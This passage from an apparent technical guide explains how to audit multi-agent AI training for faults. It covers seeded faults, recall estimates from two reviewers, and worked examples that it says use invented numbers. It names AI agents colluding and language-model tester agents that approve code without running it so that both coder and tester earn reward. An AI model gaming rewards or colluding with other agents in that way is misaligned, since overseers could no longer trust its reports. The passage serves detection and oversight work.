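4. Count how many of the seeded faults the reviewers report.
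5. Delete the faulty copy, and check that the change isn't in the real training code.

The second step can take a lot of compute because each fault may need its own training run. Scripting two robots to pass a parcel back and forth takes less, but scripted behavior may be easier to notice than a learned habit.

Suppose reviewers find 6 of 20 seeded faults. Their recall is about 30%, but with so few seeded faults the true figure could be from 12% to 54%. If they also found 9 real faults, the best estimate of the total number of real faults is 9 / 0.30 = 30, with a range from about 17 to 75. Even this rough range is more informative than the count of 9 alone.

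The estimate assumes that the seeded faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Engineers tend to plant faults they can think of, which reviewers can probably think of too. Past bugs from the team's own records are a better source. The team should also measure recall separately for faults within one agent and faults in how agents interact, since reviewers may be much worse at finding the second kind. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so seeded faults should make up only a small part of what reviewers watch.

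### Estimating what two reviewers missed

In a second method, which needs no seeded faults, two reviewers examine the same material separately. The team removes false reports and then compares the two lists. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists.

B found 6 of A's 12 faults, or half. If B also found half of all the faults, then B's 10 are half of the total:

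estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 faults, so about four of the estimated 20 remain undiscovered. The estimate depends heavily on how many faults both reviewers happen to find. With only four in common, the estimated total would be 30, and with eight it would be 15.

The estimate is too low when reviewers share blind spots. If there were 20 more faults that neither reviewer could recognize, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20, although the true total would be 40.

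The same thing happens in a milder form when some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 10 easy faults, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, the two reviewers find 12 faults each, with 8.4 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 17. Together they find about 16, so the team would think it was nearly finished when about 24 faults remained.

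Reviewers who talk to each other during the review also find more of the same faults, which lowers the estimate further. Their findings overlap less if they look for different things, for example if one watches only for collisions and the other reads only messages, and the estimate can then be too high. In practice, two experts with similar training probably miss many of the same faults, so a team should treat the estimate as a minimum. It can use the estimate to show that a review is unfinished, but not that it is complete.

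### Choosing a test for each fault

No single check covers every fault, so a team should list the faults it is most worried about and ask five questions about each. This procedure combines the methods above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Would an expert see it in one scene?** If so, review may be enough. If not, use a log query, a chart of each reward component or a probe with a known highest score.
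2. **Does it involve one agent or a relation between agents?** For a relation, follow what the agents share. If they may be colluding, force one to depart from the arrangement and see how the others respond.
3. **How many distinct policies are there?** Count policies, not copies. With m policies there are m(m + 1)/2 kinds of pair, including pairs of copies, however many agents are running.
4. **How rare is it?** If it almost never appears in normal episodes, create the situation on purpose or train an adversary.
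5. **What recall did reviewers achieve on similar seeded faults?** Use the low end of the likely range in the detection formula. If the answer is more hours than the team has, choose a test that doesn't depend on reviewers.

The numbers in the next two examples are invented to show how this works.

### Illustration: five agents in a game

Five agents share one policy and play as a team in 30-minute games. The reviewers have 60 hours, enough for 120 games.

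| Possible fault | Visible in one scene? | One agent or a relation? | Share of normal games | Seeded examples recognized | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agents crowd into one lane | Yes | Relation | 10% | 12 of 20 | Watch random games |
| A penalty applies only late in long games | No | One agent | 1% | 0 of 10 | Chart each reward component and start some games late |
| An unusual tactic beats the team | Yes, once an opponent uses it | Relation | Almost none | Not measured | Train an opposing team to exploit it |

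For the first fault, the reviewers' recall is 60% but could be as low as 36%. At 36%, they need to review 82 games for a 95% chance of catching it. That takes 41 hours, which fits the budget.

The reviewers found none of the ten seeded examples of the late penalty, so their recall for it is unlikely to be above 26%, though it may not be zero. Even at 26%, they would need 1,156 games, or 578 hours. The team should leave this fault to the reward chart. The unusual tactic almost never appears in normal games, so the reviewers would be unlikely to find it in their remaining 19 hours.

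### Illustration: 200 language-model agents

A team of 200 agents writes software. It consists of 50 copies each of four separately trained policies, for planning, coding, testing and documentation. There are 19,900 pairs of agents but only 10 kinds of pair, including pairs of agents with the same policy.

The developers are most worried about coders and testers, because both earn reward when a tester approves the code. Testers might learn to approve code without running it. A single approval message would look normal, because the fault is in how the two policies interact. Suppose this fault affects 2% of exchanges between coders and testers, and reviewers recognized 5 of 20 seeded examples. Their recall would be about 25%, but it could be as low as 9%.

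If reviewers notice the fault in 9% of the exchanges that show it, they would need to read 1,663 random exchanges for a 95% chance of catching it. At ten minutes each, that would take 277 hours, and they have 40. A query can instead list every approval with no test run since the last change to the code. Some of these will be harmless, such as approvals of a change that only corrects a comment. If 20% of the listed exchanges show the fault, reviewers need to read 165 of them for the same 95% chance, which takes about 28 hours. They can spend the remaining 12 hours on random exchanges of all ten kinds, since the query finds only one kind of fault.

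The team can also test the testers by sending them deliberately broken code under the names of ordinary coders. If testers approve 2% of code without running it, 149 broken submissions give a 95% chance of at least one wrong approval. Software can count the approvals, so nobody has to notice the problem. Honest testers make mistakes too, so the team should send the same code to testers that never trained with these coders. If both groups approve it equally often, joint training is probably not the cause.
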